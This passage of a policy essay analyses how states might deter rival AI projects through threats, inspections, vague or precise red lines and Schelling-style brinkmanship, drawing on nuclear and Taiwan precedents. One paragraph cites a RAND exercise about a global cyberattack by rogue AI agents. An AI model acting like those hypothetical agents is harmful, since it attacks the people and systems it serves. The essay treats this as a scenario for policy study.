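In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) model how states behave when they cannot see clearly what a rival is building. They point out that most large and rapid shifts in power come from military investments that a state chooses to make, rather than from the economic growth commonly thought to provoke preventive attacks. If other states can see these investments perfectly, peace prevails in their model, because the threat of preventive war deters the investment. If they cannot, a state may be tempted to build in secret and present the result as a fait accompli. Its rivals know this, so they may attack without conclusive evidence that it is building anything.

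In 2003, for example, the United States and its allies invaded Iraq, partly to stop Saddam Hussein from getting nuclear weapons, and then found that he had ended the programme years before.

AI does not fit this model neatly. Companies announce the size of their investments, but outsiders can't see whether a data centre is being used to serve customers or to design the next AI system. A rival therefore has many reasons for suspicion but little evidence that could confirm it or rule it out.

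*A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) models a state that develops a nuclear weapon in stages, partly by chance, while another state gets only occasional intelligence about its progress. The second state tolerates the programme at first and attacks when success seems close, either because it has learned that the programme has reached an advanced stage or because it has gone so long without intelligence that it no longer dares to wait. The same two states can therefore end up with the first acquiring a bomb before the second expects it, a crisis that passes when reassuring news arrives, or a "mistaken" war over a programme that was getting nowhere.

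The same thing could happen with AI. Suppose a project has a 10% chance each month of starting a recursion unseen, and that a recursion would certainly lead to the feared harm. After four months without news, a rival should put the chance that a recursion has begun at 34%. After five months, the chance is 41%, which is above the 40% at which a strike is worthwhile. The rival would then attack without having seen any sign of a recursion, and there would be a 59% chance that none had begun.

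Secrecy can therefore hurt a builder who means to respect the line. In this example, a visit proving that no recursion was under way would reset the rival's estimate to zero.

Bas and Coe also compared their model with 219 peacetime cases in which someone had estimated how close a nuclear programme was to success, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives*. Preventive attacks followed in about 6% of the cases where success seemed less than four years away, and in 1.9% of the others. States were more than 14 times as likely to seriously consider an attack when success seemed near.

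The timing fits the model, but a builder might pay more attention to the other 94% of cases, in which states held back even though a rival seemed close to the bomb. If one programme can account for several cases, its total risk is higher, but a w of 6% is still far below the certainty assumed in the calculations above.

They find that better monitoring can encourage a state to seek nuclear weapons, because a rival that knows a programme is at an early stage will feel less urgency to attack. The programme may then succeed before the rival gets another clear look. Policies that slow a programme can have the same effect, because the rival feels it has time and the builder has less reason to fear an attack. By the same reasoning, AI's rapid progress should make a rival less patient.

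### What outsiders can see

Arnold's essay describes four problems with watching a rival's AI projects. One is that counting chips and computing power misses improvements in algorithms. He also expects progress to come in spurts too quick for spies to follow.

The work is also spread out. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories developing frontier models, most of them at more than one site, and there are others in Europe. The last problem he raises is how a rival reacts to spying. The rival cannot easily tell whether an intruder in its network is checking for a recursion or stealing the means to start one, and it may respond with more secrecy or with disinformation that makes its progress look slower than it is.

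His main evidence is DeepSeek, a Chinese company. In January 2025 it released R1, a model that had cost much less to develop than leading American models and had needed much less infrastructure. The release shocked the stock markets, and senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them, although DeepSeek was not hiding and let anyone download the model. But R1 brought DeepSeek closer to the American companies without putting it clearly ahead. Analysts who miss a rival catching up might still notice one pulling away, although they would have less time to act.

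Companies' newest systems are harder to see. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, a November article for the news site Axios, Mills (2026) reported that many employees of these two leading American developers no longer believe their strongest internal models can be safely released. The models are far more capable than anything the companies sell. Staff are debating whether to keep future ones for internal use only, as many of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed had expected. A foreign government that judged these companies by their products would underestimate their strongest systems.

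But secrets of this kind do not seem to keep well in the United States. More than two dozen people spoke to Axios. *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic had itself disclosed the internal model in August, that it was apparently more powerful than the company's top model, Mythos, and that there was no plan to release it. A Chinese intelligence service could learn all this from the news, and presumably knows more. Arnold describes security at most leading laboratories as remarkably or shockingly lax, as do Hendrycks and Khoja.

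American spies probably have a harder job in China than Chinese spies have in the United States. Chinese companies publish many of their models, which helps, but Arnold expects China's laboratories to be much more difficult to infiltrate, and the Chinese state can watch its own citizens with few restrictions. So China may be more likely to notice a crossing, though the United States may be more likely to succeed in hitting the project once it has noticed one.

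Hendrycks and Khoja reply to Arnold that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. This fairly defends MAIM against the charge that it causes the danger. But a builder deciding whether to cross a line will consider only whether it would be caught. If it probably wouldn't be, the threat is weak, whatever the cause of the poor visibility.

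### What verification could add

Inspections would help with both delay and error. If inspectors had a 60% chance each month of noticing a recursion, instead of 20%, p in the first table would rise from 25% to 59% for a three-month recursion but stay at zero for a two-week one. If inspections also raised detection in the alarm example from 80% to 95% and cut false alarms from 10% to 1%, a single alarm would be right 83% of the time. The government would then have reason to strike at once, and 2p − q would be about 1.3.

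But the chance that a strike works, k, still limits what a threat can deter. If strikes work 70% of the time, even perfect detection deters a builder only if the prize is worth less than about 2.3 times the loss.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) describes what such a system might look like. The United States and China would have to declare training runs above a certain size in advance. Data centres would keep records that nobody could alter without leaving a trace, and some chips could use cryptography to prove how much work they had done without revealing what it was. A joint secretariat would compare the records with chip inventories and ask for access when something looked wrong. The system would give each side the warning that a threatening state lacks, though it would not limit how powerful AI became.

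Abecassis objects that a state needs inspections before it can make the threat that is supposed to win them, and this is a serious problem. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can start with the spying and sabotage states can already carry out, and develop into a system of verification later. They add that states won't rush to accept inspectors without a strong reason, and that a threat gives them one. Once inspections exist, they could support earlier red lines with wider safety margins, even if a recursion proves too late a point to act.

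The reply is stronger than it may look, because a government loses much less by letting inspectors in than by giving up a project. Suppose a government has no plan to cross the line and would gain only 2 by refusing inspectors, from keeping some commercial secrets. If it would lose 10 in a strike, its critical probability is 2/12, or 17%. Even a threat that relied on ordinary spying might reach that. A government that planned to cross would give up the whole of G by letting inspectors in, so it would refuse, and its refusal would be evidence of the plan.

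Real governments don't always behave this way. Saddam obstructed inspectors in the 1990s although he had little left to hide. Abecassis warns that anything a state reveals under duress would need very close checking before anyone trusted it.

A builder may also refuse now because it hopes for a better offer later. In Bas and Coe's *Give Peace a (Second) Chance*, on nuclear programmes, rivals can reach a deal only if costly conflict would follow without one. Deals are most likely when the programme is rudimentary or seems close to success. Early deals rest on sanctions, while late ones rest on the threat of immediate conflict and have to be more generous. A state that expects a generous late deal will turn down the early one and keep building. An AI power might do the same, refusing inspectors today to get a better deal for its restraint in a few years.

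Daley thinks the leader of the race may have no reason to agree to verification. If a lead in AI could become permanent, the leader would lose part of its value by giving a rival early warning. Reciprocal warning makes more sense if neither side expects a small lead to last. Verification would therefore be easiest to agree on when G is small, but a moderately believable threat would probably be enough in that case anyway.

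### Three inspections or seven

Early in 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometer readings could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Daley points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, not seismologists' figures. The Soviets also had to consider how much an inspector might see.

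If 20 tremors a year were suspicious and one was a bomb test, inspectors choosing sites at random would have a 15% chance of finding it with three visits and a 35% chance with seven. If three of the tremors were bomb tests, the chances of finding at least one would be about 40% and 75%. A country that needs a series of tests is much easier to catch than one that needs a single test, and an AI builder might need to cross the line only once.

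Inspecting an AI project would also expose more than inspecting a field above a suspected test. Daley draws on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that the access that reassures a rival can also reveal what to attack. An inspector who learned which buildings held the chips and how they got their power would have most of a target list. That raises k for the inspecting state and q for the inspected one.

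Better technology doesn't remove this problem. Daley expects improved AI to catch more cheating in the same records, but also to extract more secrets from them. The inspected state would then want to hand over fewer records, and opponents of the agreement in the other country would point to the gaps and demand more.

The two governments never agreed on how many inspections to allow. The treaty they signed later in 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground tests, the only kind that needed inspectors on the ground. An AI agreement reached the same way would probably cover the big training runs that satellites and electricity records can reveal, but not recursive self-improvement.

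## Does a vague line deter better or worse than a precise one?

A government that can't decide where to put an AI red line could leave it vague on purpose. Strategists call this strategic ambiguity. A threat can be vague about where the line is, what the response will be, or whether there will be one at all, and the best-known examples differ in which of these they leave open.

| Threat | Is the forbidden act clear? | Is the response clear? | Is it clear that one would follow? |
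| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| American policy on Taiwan | Mostly: a Chinese attack | No | No, on purpose |
| American warning to Iraq, 1991 | Yes: three named acts | No: "a terrible price" | Yes |
| NATO's rule on Russian aircraft | No: a "direct threat" | Yes: shooting them down | Yes, if commanders see such a threat |
| American nuclear threat over cyberattacks | No: a sufficiently destructive attack | Partly: nuclear weapons are an option | No, only that it might |
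| MAIM | No: a bid for AI dominance | No: anything from sabotage to missiles | No, since the threat is mostly unspoken |

### The case for vagueness

With a precise line, the other side knows how far it can safely go. Iran stayed just under Netanyahu's limit on enriched uranium while installing thousands more centrifuges. Harvard students argued in a debate summarised in the Belfer Center's *Debating U.S. Commitments to Taiwan* that a clearly stated tripwire might invite China to try everything short of it. An AI company facing a limit of 10²⁶ operations would presumably train with 9 × 10²⁵.

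Hendrycks and Khoja argue that vagueness can be an asset. The United States has hinted that it might respond to a cyberattack with nuclear weapons but has never said how destructive the attack would have to be, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja also point to law, where deliberately loose words such as "reasonable" still constrain people. They consider tax law, which mostly avoids such words, particularly fragile, presumably because people find ways around exact rules.

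The power grid is fairly weak evidence. Russian hackers cut the power to part of Ukraine in 2015, so some states have the ability, but few would have much to gain from blacking out America in peacetime. A precise threat might have worked just as well. In law, "reasonable" works because courts interpret it in case after case until people can predict the rulings, and the loser can appeal. But a state threatening an AI project would be judging its own case, and the target could not appeal against an attack.

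Vagueness also lets the threatening state stay out of a war it would regret. Under the American policy described in Brookings' *The case for greater clarity and less ambiguity in the Taiwan Strait*, Washington declines to say publicly whether it would intervene if China attacked Taiwan. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, has collected arguments for this policy, including that uncertainty makes Beijing more cautious and that a clear commitment would let others dictate America's military decisions. RAND's *'Strategic Ambiguity' May Have U.S. and Taiwan Trapped in a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) calls the aim "dual deterrence". China is meant to hold off attacking because it might face American forces, and Taiwan is meant to avoid provoking China because it might have to fight alone.

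*Strategic Ambiguity or Commitment*, a formal model, finds that a policy deters best when it is ambiguous in Ellsberg's sense, meaning that people do not know the odds they face. Under such a policy, China behaves as if the United States would defend Taiwan, and Taiwan behaves as if the United States would not. Vagueness works in the model because each side acts on the possibility it likes least, but a confident leader might assume the best. The model also fits AI only in part, because a red line around a rival's project usually involves no third party, like Taiwan, that also needs restraining.

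The policy's record doesn't prove much either. China has not invaded, but for most of the period it lacked the ships and aircraft to try.

### A line at 100, or somewhere from 50 to 150

Suppose a developer gains x by taking its AI to level x, up to 150, and gains nothing if the threatening state strikes. Assume the state notices every crossing of its line and every strike works.

With a precise line at 100, the developer can get 100 for certain by stopping there. If it is sure that crossing the line would bring a strike, going further leaves it with nothing. If it thinks a strike is 50% likely, its best option beyond the line is to go all the way to 150, which is worth 75 on average. In both cases, it stops at 100.

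Now suppose the developer thinks the line is equally likely to be anywhere from 50 to 150. The chance that level x crosses it is (x − 50)/100. If a strike is certain to follow, the developer keeps its gain with probability (150 − x)/100, so level x is worth, on average,

x(150 − x)/100.

This is highest at x = 75, where it comes to about 56. The vague line stops the developer 25 below the precise one.

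If the developer only half believes in the strike, its chance of losing everything at level x falls to (x − 50)/200, and level x is worth

x(250 − x)/200.

This peaks at about 78, when x = 125. The developer now goes 25 further than it would under the precise line. For any belief w in between, the developer stops at 25 + 50/w.

| Developer's belief in a strike (w) | Where it stops, precise line at 100 | Where it stops, line anywhere from 50 to 150 |
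| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 100 | 75 |
| 80% | 100 | 87.5 |
| 67% | 100 | 100 |
| 50% | 100 | 125 |
| 40% | 100 | 150 |
| 30% | 150 | 150 |

Vagueness helps deterrence only if the target already believes the threat. Crossing a precise line even slightly brings the whole risk of a strike at once, which can stop even a developer who doubts the threat. With a vague line, each further step adds only a little risk, so such a developer will keep going.

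A vague line can also lead to attacks even when it restrains the developer. A developer that stops at 75 still has a 25% chance of having crossed the line and being attacked. A precise line at 75 would have stopped the developer at the same point without any attacks, as long as w was at least 50%. In this example, then, a vague line works better than a precise one only if the precise one is in the wrong place.

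The vague line would deter better if a strike also cost the developer 50. The developer would then stop at 50 with w at 100%, and at 100 with w at 50%. A narrower range would also help. If the developer thought the line was somewhere from 80 to 120, it would stop at 80 even with w at 50%, because the risk would climb quickly after that. A slightly vague line therefore works much like a precise line at the lower end of the range. Vagueness weakens deterrence when the range is wide, and for AI it would be very wide.

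### Russian aircraft over NATO countries

Delaney gives NATO's airspace as an example of vagueness that deters. Nobody has said exactly what a Russian jet or drone would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but Russia would probably be more aggressive if it knew that nothing would happen. This is very likely true, but it only shows that some risk deters better than none, not that a vague line deters better than a clear one.

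Russia has tested NATO's line repeatedly. A researcher's count in Fortune (2026) lists four violations of NATO airspace in 2022, five in 2023, six in 2024 and 18 in 2025, though it includes drones that were only probably Russian. According to Delany (2025), in *NATO sticks to guns as allies talk tough on Russian jets*, the alliance insisted in September 2025 that it was ready to shoot if there was a direct threat, but its members disagreed in public about how forceful to be. Ivasiv (2026), in *Managing the Skies*, calls the usual response "managed ambiguity". Governments intercept, protest and then classify the event as an "incident", which means the alliance does not have to treat it as a crisis.

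Military experts consulted by CEPA, a Washington think tank, warned that NATO must set clear red lines and enforce them or risk losing its ability to deter. The count doesn't prove them right, because Russia was launching far more drones at Ukraine by 2025 and some would have strayed whatever NATO said. But the pattern looks a bit like the half-believed threat in the example, where the target keeps pushing, but not as far as it could.

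### What held Iraq back in 1991

On 9 January 1991, a week before the Gulf War began, President George H. W. Bush warned Saddam Hussein in a letter not to use chemical or biological weapons or destroy Kuwait's oil installations. He wrote that he would also hold Saddam responsible for terrorism against the coalition. Iraq would pay "a terrible price", but Bush did not say what it would be. His secretary of state, James Baker, deliberately left Iraq's foreign minister with the impression that the response could be nuclear, but Bush had already ruled out nuclear retaliation in December, as Sagan (2000) recounts in *Why the United States Should Not Use Nuclear Threats*.

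Iraq did not use its chemical or biological weapons. Iraqi officials later said that the nuclear threat had stopped them, and Washington made "calculated ambiguity" its policy. Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, distrusts the Iraqi account because Saddam gained sympathy by posing as the victim of nuclear threats, and it sounded better to say that he had spared his people a nuclear attack than that he had feared losing power. Iraq did do the other two things the letter had warned against. Saddam ordered terrorist attacks on American targets, and his troops set fire to Kuwait's oil fields.

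Baker had made a clear threat to the foreign minister that if Iraq used chemical or biological weapons, the United States would aim to remove the regime. Iraq did not use them, but it did carry out the two acts that had drawn only a vague threat. This is a single case, and Saddam may have had other reasons, but it supports clarity at least as well as vagueness.

The bluff may also be hard to repeat. Bush and Baker both revealed in their memoirs that they had never meant to use nuclear weapons. Sagan expects that later presidents who make such a threat will feel pressure to be more explicit, so that it doesn't look like the same bluff.

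### The commitment trap

Sagan doubts that vagueness leaves a leader free to back down. An adversary can judge most of what makes a threat credible before anyone speaks, including the interests at stake, the likely consequences of retaliation, the leader's reputation and the legitimacy of the response. Making the threat mainly increases the damage to the leader's reputation if nothing follows. That damage is part of B, the loss from backing down, which can push a leader into Reiter's "wrong war" if deterrence fails. Sagan calls this the commitment trap, and his reply to critics, *Responding to Chemical and Biological Threats*, applies it to threats "stated ambiguously or clearly".

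His main example is the Cuban missile crisis. In September 1962 Kennedy said that "the gravest issues would arise" if the Soviets put offensive missiles in Cuba, and later that the United States "would act". He didn't say how in either statement. When the missiles turned up in October, he told his advisers, "Last month I should have said that we don't care," because he had concluded that his own words forced him to respond.

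Kennedy was clear about the missiles but vague about how he would respond. His staff had a speech ready for an air strike, and he was still free to choose a naval blockade instead, but he didn't feel free to do nothing. Snyder and Borghard found that leaders often back out of vague threats, but many of those threats also left open what would count as a violation. So leaders seem able to back out because they were vague about the line, while being vague about the response mostly lets them choose how to act.

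A vague AI threat could commit one government to striking but not another. Suppose abandoning a vague threat does a government half as much harm as abandoning a clear one, so that B is 9 instead of 18, and that a conflict brings a loss of 20 as before. A government that expects to avert a loss of 5 by striking will strike only if B is above 15, so the clear threat commits it and the vague one doesn't. A government that expects to avert a loss of 15 will strike if B is above 5, so even the vague threat would draw it into a war it would have avoided by saying nothing.

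In the original article, Sagan wanted the United States to replace calculated ambiguity with a firm commitment to prompt and devastating conventional retaliation. More than 20 years later, *Just and Unjust Nuclear Deterrence* (Sagan, 2023) still called for replacing calculated ambiguity.

### Cheap to draw and easy to misread

Since a vague line lets a government claim later that nobody crossed it, drawing one costs almost nothing and tells the target very little.

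A vague line may even lead the target to the wrong conclusion. The Washington Examiner's *Games Countries Play* describes a three-round game in which the United States announces its commitment to Taiwan, China decides whether to attack, and the United States decides whether to respond. Announcing a weak commitment while planning a strong response is the worst combination, because it encourages the attack. A government that is sure it would strike therefore does better to say so. If most determined governments do, rivals will suspect that those that stay vague are reluctant to strike.

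American policy on Taiwan has this problem. After meeting Xi in May 2026, Trump declined to reveal whether he would defend the island, telling reporters "I don't want to say", according to The Washington Times. He also said America was not looking to fight a war 9,500 miles away. Chatham House's *Trump's approach to Taiwan could jeopardize its future* (2026) objects that ambiguity deters only when backed by credible resolve, which the worked example also suggests. Jacques deLisle's *Losing the Ambiguity, Missing the Strategy* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2026) describes an "unstrategic ambiguity" in American commitments. Xi was much plainer at the same summit, telling Trump that mishandling Taiwan could put the entire relationship in jeopardy, according to Chew's *Trump and Xi didn't 'talk much' about Taiwan* (2026).

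But a government may stay silent even when it is willing to act, because clear statements have drawbacks. When Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said that Japan would consider a military response to an invasion of Taiwan, China's foreign minister said she had "crossed a red line", according to The American Conservative. An article in War on the Rocks argues that nobody will search old speeches for clues about American resolve once a crisis starts, so Washington can't remove the ambiguity and should work out how to use it well.

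A target can also misjudge where a vague line is. Benson notes in *Constructing International Security* that people have blamed many wars on vague commitments, most famously Britain's in July 1914. The foreign secretary, Edward Grey, would neither promise Germany that Britain would stay neutral nor give France and Russia a firm guarantee. Germany went to war with both, and Britain joined within days. Historians still disagree about whether a clear warning would have stopped Germany.

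In the worked example, suppose the state's line is equally likely to be anywhere from 50 to 150, but an optimistic developer thinks the range is 100 to 200. Even if the developer is sure that crossing the line would bring a strike, it goes to 100 and thinks it is perfectly safe, when there is a 50% chance that it has already crossed the line.

### When the target is vague too

*Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) is probably the best-known formal treatment of the subject, but it studies a weak state that is vague about its own weapons, not a state that is vague about its red line. In the model, a strong state must decide whether to attack the weak one. "Doves" never want to attack, "hawks" always do, and "opportunists" attack only if the weak state is unarmed.

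Demanding inspections can make a weak state more likely to arm, because inspectors who reveal everything would expose it to opportunists if it were unarmed. If it can refuse inspections, doubt about whether it has weapons protects it. Suppose an opportunist would gain 3 by attacking an unarmed state and lose 7 by attacking an armed one. The opportunist would hold back once it thought the chance of weapons was above 30%. The weak state then has less need to build weapons, and in some versions of the model both sides end up better off. However, the strong state sometimes makes mistakes, such as attacking a state that turns out to be armed.

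Baliga and Sjöström think Saddam relied on this kind of doubt. He told his inner circle that Iraq had no such weapons, but he rejected a suggestion to remove all doubt about it because he thought the truth would encourage his enemies.

The model is relevant to AI inspections, though it doesn't directly cover whether a threatening state should make its red line vague. A country that is behind in AI might refuse inspectors to hide how far behind it is. A refusal is therefore weaker evidence of a secret project than it looks, and a government that treats it as proof could repeat the mistake made over Iraq in 2003.

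### Vagueness that nobody chose

An AI red line would be vague mainly because nobody can define superintelligence or an intelligence recursion precisely enough to draw a sharp one. RUSI's *US Policy on Taiwan and the Perils of 'Strategic Ambiguity'* similarly argues that US ambiguity over Taiwan often hides real uncertainty in Washington about what it would do.

A developer that thinks the line is somewhere from 50 to 150 could make the same calculation whether the other government has a secret figure or no figure. So Hendrycks and Khoja could be right that an unavoidably vague line still makes developers careful.

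A government with a secret line and one with no line probably differ in w. Officials who have never agreed on a line would have to argue about it while the project went on, and RUSI adds that ambiguity gets in the way of planning. A new secretary of state may be told only that the policy is strategic ambiguity. A builder who knows this has good reason to put w below 67%, the level at which the wide vague line stopped being better than the precise one. A government with a secret line can also reveal it privately to a rival that is about to cross it by accident.

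Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a line can be too vague, and say a threat of sabotage tied to "vacuous thresholds like 'AGI'" would not shape a rival's expectations. One reason is that people define AGI differently. In the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, the editors didn't ask for a common definition, and each contributor supplied their own. Even two governments that agreed on a definition could disagree by years about when someone had met it.

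Sarah Kreps warns in her chapter that the main danger is a long period of "technological ambiguity" before AGI, when states are unsure what their rivals have and may miscalculate. She suggests that a faster and more open race could be safer because everyone would know roughly where everyone else stood. Miles Brundage, in the next chapter, thinks racing itself is the danger because it makes companies and countries cut corners on safety. If Kreps is right about the period before AGI, a builder facing a vague line would have to guess where it was, while the other government would have to guess how far the project had advanced.

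### Sharpening the line over time

Hendrycks and Khoja see a vague line as a starting point. In continuing talks, states could tell each other how they would respond to particular developments. If the talks failed, the builder would learn from the first small acts of sabotage that it had gone too far. Delaney likewise argues that China would probably begin with cyberattacks and minor sabotage, which would leave time for negotiation before anything worse.

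NATO's defense of its airspace suggests how a rival might learn where a vague line lies. Vivdych (2026), in *Kh-101s, a helicopter, and drones*, reports that in November 2026 Poland's military authorized shooting down a Russian drone, then held fire when it turned east. Moscow could learn that Poland was willing to shoot and that turning back made a difference. But this process is slow. Russian missiles had crashed in Poland days earlier, and Katola (2026), in *After Russian missiles crash in Poland, Rubio backs Warsaw's right*, reports that the allies were still split over shooting such missiles down over Ukraine, which NATO's secretary general said they had debated for years. AI developers might not need years to get from the first warning to the finished system.

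A small response can also send the wrong message if it fails. NATO jets twice failed to shoot down a drone over Lithuania that month, according to Euronews' *NATO jets twice tried and failed to shoot down a drone* (2026).

Even when a small response succeeds, the builder learns more about where the line is than about whether a strike would follow. Suppose the builder thinks the other government is equally likely to be resolute or reluctant. If resolute governments would launch a minor cyberattack 80% of the time and reluctant ones 60% of the time, seeing one raises the chance that the government is resolute only from 50% to 57%. If the response were demanding enough that reluctant governments would try it only 20% of the time, while resolute ones still would 80% of the time, the chance would rise to 80%.

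The developer also learns from a government's failure to respond. Suppose the developer in the worked example reaches 125 and nobody responds. If the government were resolute, there would be only a 25% chance that its line lay beyond 125, so the developer should lower its estimate that the government is resolute from 50% to 20%. A government that plans to make its line more precise later has to start responding early, before the developer concludes from its silence that there is no line.

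The Harvard students considered a mixed policy for Taiwan, with a firm line against invasion and vagueness about blockades and lesser pressure. An AI version could name a precise, visible trigger, such as refusing inspectors entry to a large cluster of chips, and leave the response vague. Kennedy's experience suggests that such a threat would commit a leader to do something. But a builder might see an 80% chance of some response and only a one-in-four chance that the response would be a strike. It would then put w at 20%, and if the prize were big enough, it would accept the sanctions and carry on.

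## Can a threat work by raising the risk of war instead of promising a strike?

A builder who doubts that any leader would order a strike may still fear that war could start without anyone ordering it. Schelling based his theory of "the threat that leaves something to chance" on this fear in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A state that would never choose all-out war can still believably take a step that carries a small risk of one.

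*Arms and Influence* illustrates this with two people in a rowing boat. If one threatens to tip the boat and drown them both unless the other rows, the other won't believe the threat. Rocking the boat is more persuasive, because the person rocking it doesn't fully control whether it tips.

The usual historical example is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Kennedy's naval blockade raised the risk of war, though it did not itself remove any missiles. It brought American and Soviet ships close together while both countries' forces were on alert, and left Khrushchev to decide how long that should go on. On 27 October Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without permission from Moscow, and another American plane strayed into Soviet airspace by mistake. Khrushchev agreed the next day to withdraw the missiles. Kennedy later put the odds of war at "between one in three and even".

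Cuba isn't a clean test of the theory. American forces were also preparing to invade, and Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. Khrushchev may have backed down to avoid a likely invasion, or because he was offered a decent deal.

### A contest over risk

The political scientist Robert Powell turned Schelling's idea into a formal model in a 1988 article and a 1990 book, *Nuclear Deterrence Theory*. Two states take turns choosing whether to give in, launch an all-out attack, or stay in the crisis and raise the risk that it gets out of hand. Attacking makes no sense while the other side can retaliate, so the crisis becomes a contest over who will bear more risk.

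In this model, a state's resolve is the largest risk of disaster it would run rather than give in. It equals G/(G + L), where G is the value of the prize and L is the loss from war. If the prize is worth 10 and war would mean a loss of 100, the builder's resolve is 10/110, or about 9%. If the builder feared only the loss of a data centre worth 10, its resolve would be 50%. So a threat of war can work even if the builder thinks war is quite unlikely.

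If both states knew each other's resolve, the less resolute one would give in at once and neither would run any risk. The danger arises because they don't know, so each may hold out a little longer to see whether the other will give in, and the more resolute state doesn't always win.

### A year at 2% a month

Suppose each month of a forbidden project carries a 2% risk of a war in which each side would lose 100. Each side's expected loss is then 2 a month. The target stops if it values a month's progress at 1 but continues if it values it at 3. If it continues for a year, the total risk of war reaches 21.5%.

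The threatening state has to accept the same risk. Take the government that saw a 10% chance of a harm of 100 from a rival's project. Its threat to strike was a bluff, because a strike would have caused it a loss of 20 and averted only 5. Running a 2% risk of war for one month means an expected loss of only 2, and if the target gave up, the government would avoid an expected loss of 10. The risk is therefore worth running if there is more than a one-in-five chance that the target gives up. This government can believably threaten to raise the risk of war for a month, even though it can't believably threaten to strike.

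It can't believably threaten to do so for a year. By then the risk it had run would amount to an expected loss of 21.5, and a stubborn target can work out that this is more than the loss of 10 it was trying to avoid.

The threatening state could instead raise the risk of war month by month. Suppose the risk is 1% in the first month and rises by one point each month. A target that thinks a month's progress is worth a 3.5% risk of war quits in the fourth month, after a combined risk of 5.9%. But if the target would accept 6.5% a month and the threatening state no more than 4.5%, the threatening state quits in the fifth month, after a combined risk of 9.7%, and the project continues. This example assumes that each side looks only one month ahead. In practice, either side might hold out longer in the hope that the other was about to quit.

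With AI, much of the prize may come only at the end. Suppose a project is worth nothing until it is finished and 10 after that. If the risk of war is a steady 2% a month, a builder who is five months from finishing should stop, but one who is four months away should carry on. In the last month, the risk would have to be above 9% to stop the builder. A constant risk therefore deters early projects but fails against nearly finished ones, which frighten rivals most.

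### The ladder as a source of risk

MAIM's ladder, from spying up to strikes on data centres, makes more sense as a way to raise the risk of war than as a list of ways to stop a project. A covert cyberattack with a 5% chance of destroying a project worth 10 to its builder threatens an average loss of only 0.5. If the attack also carries a 2% risk of a war in which the builder would lose 100, that adds another 2. Most of the builder's expected loss then comes from a war that the attacker doesn't want either.

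Here are invented risks of war for each rung. The 20% for strikes matches the earlier assumption that the attacker loses 20 by striking, if it would lose 100 in a war.

| Rung | Risk of war in a month | Risk of war after six months on that rung |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spying | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Covert sabotage | 0.5% | 3% |
| Open cyberattacks | 2% | 11% |
| Strikes on data centres | 20% | 74% |

If a government needed a risk of just over 9% to stop a nearly finished project, cyberattacks would carry too little risk and strikes, the next rung, far more than necessary. The real risks might be spaced differently, but nobody knows what they are, so a government couldn't pick the rung with just enough risk to stop the project.

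### Where the chance comes from

Sabotage can raise the risk of war if the victim blames the wrong country. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a RAND exercise in which players acted as senior American officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. A key need was to identify the attacker correctly. In a world where states sabotage each other's AI projects, officials might easily mistake an attack by rogue AI for a rival's work and retaliate. This kind of risk also doesn't help the threatening state, since a target that blames someone else doesn't learn that it should stop its project.

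Another source of risk is damage to civilian services, such as the disruption to banking after the drone strikes in the Gulf. An attacker aiming only at a training run might accidentally shut down a hospital's records system, and if patients died, the target's leaders would find it much harder not to respond.

Governments also misread each other. *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* (Swaine, 2026) describes a closed-door crisis simulation in which the American team thought it was signalling restraint and the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. If that happened over a data centre, both sides could escalate while each believed it was not escalating.

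An AI crisis could also put leaders under more time pressure. Kennedy's advisers debated for most of a week before he told the public about the missiles, but officials who thought a rival's AI was weeks from dominance might not wait that long. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes another RAND exercise, in which players who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage favoured a more aggressive response that would have bypassed the government's normal procedures. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, add that current AI systems could speed up escalation and swamp leaders with information in a crisis.

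RAND has also built a game called Breakwater to explore instability in the US–China AI rivalry, and RAND's *Abby Doll — Publications* lists a 2026 report of initial observations from the game. Games can show how officials might misjudge one another, but not whether the real monthly risk of war is 0.2% or 2%, because the players know that nobody will fire anything.

### Keeping the risk small

A red line for AI might have to last for years, with several projects close to it at any time. If that kept the risk of war at 2% a month for five years, the total chance of war would be about 70%. To hold the five-year total to 10%, the monthly risk would have to stay below about 0.18%. But a builder's expected loss each month would then be only about 0.18% of the loss from a war, so the threat would deter only a project of almost no value.

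The total would be much lower if crossings were rare and short, as they would be if the threat worked. But the threat might not work well against companies that drift over a line a few percentage points at a time.

Hotlines and agreed rules about what each step of escalation means can prevent accidents, but they also remove some of the danger that is meant to deter. They are still worthwhile where they prevent wars unrelated to the red line, because a risk that a rival faces whether or not it crosses the line does not deter it from crossing.

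### When waiting isn't safe

David Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* compares nuclear brinkmanship with an AI race. A state that backs down in nuclear brinkmanship usually keeps most of what it had before the crisis, while one that backs down in an AI race may lose its position to a rival that keeps going.

In a simple example, a nuclear first strike has an 80% chance of disarming the enemy. Launching it lowers the attacker's payoff by 1, and retaliation after a failed strike lowers it by another 100. The expected payoff from attacking is 0.8 times the value of the prize, minus 20, minus 1. The payoff from not attacking is 0, so attacking is better only if the prize is worth more than 26.25. If retaliation lowered the payoff by 200, the prize would have to be worth more than 51.25.

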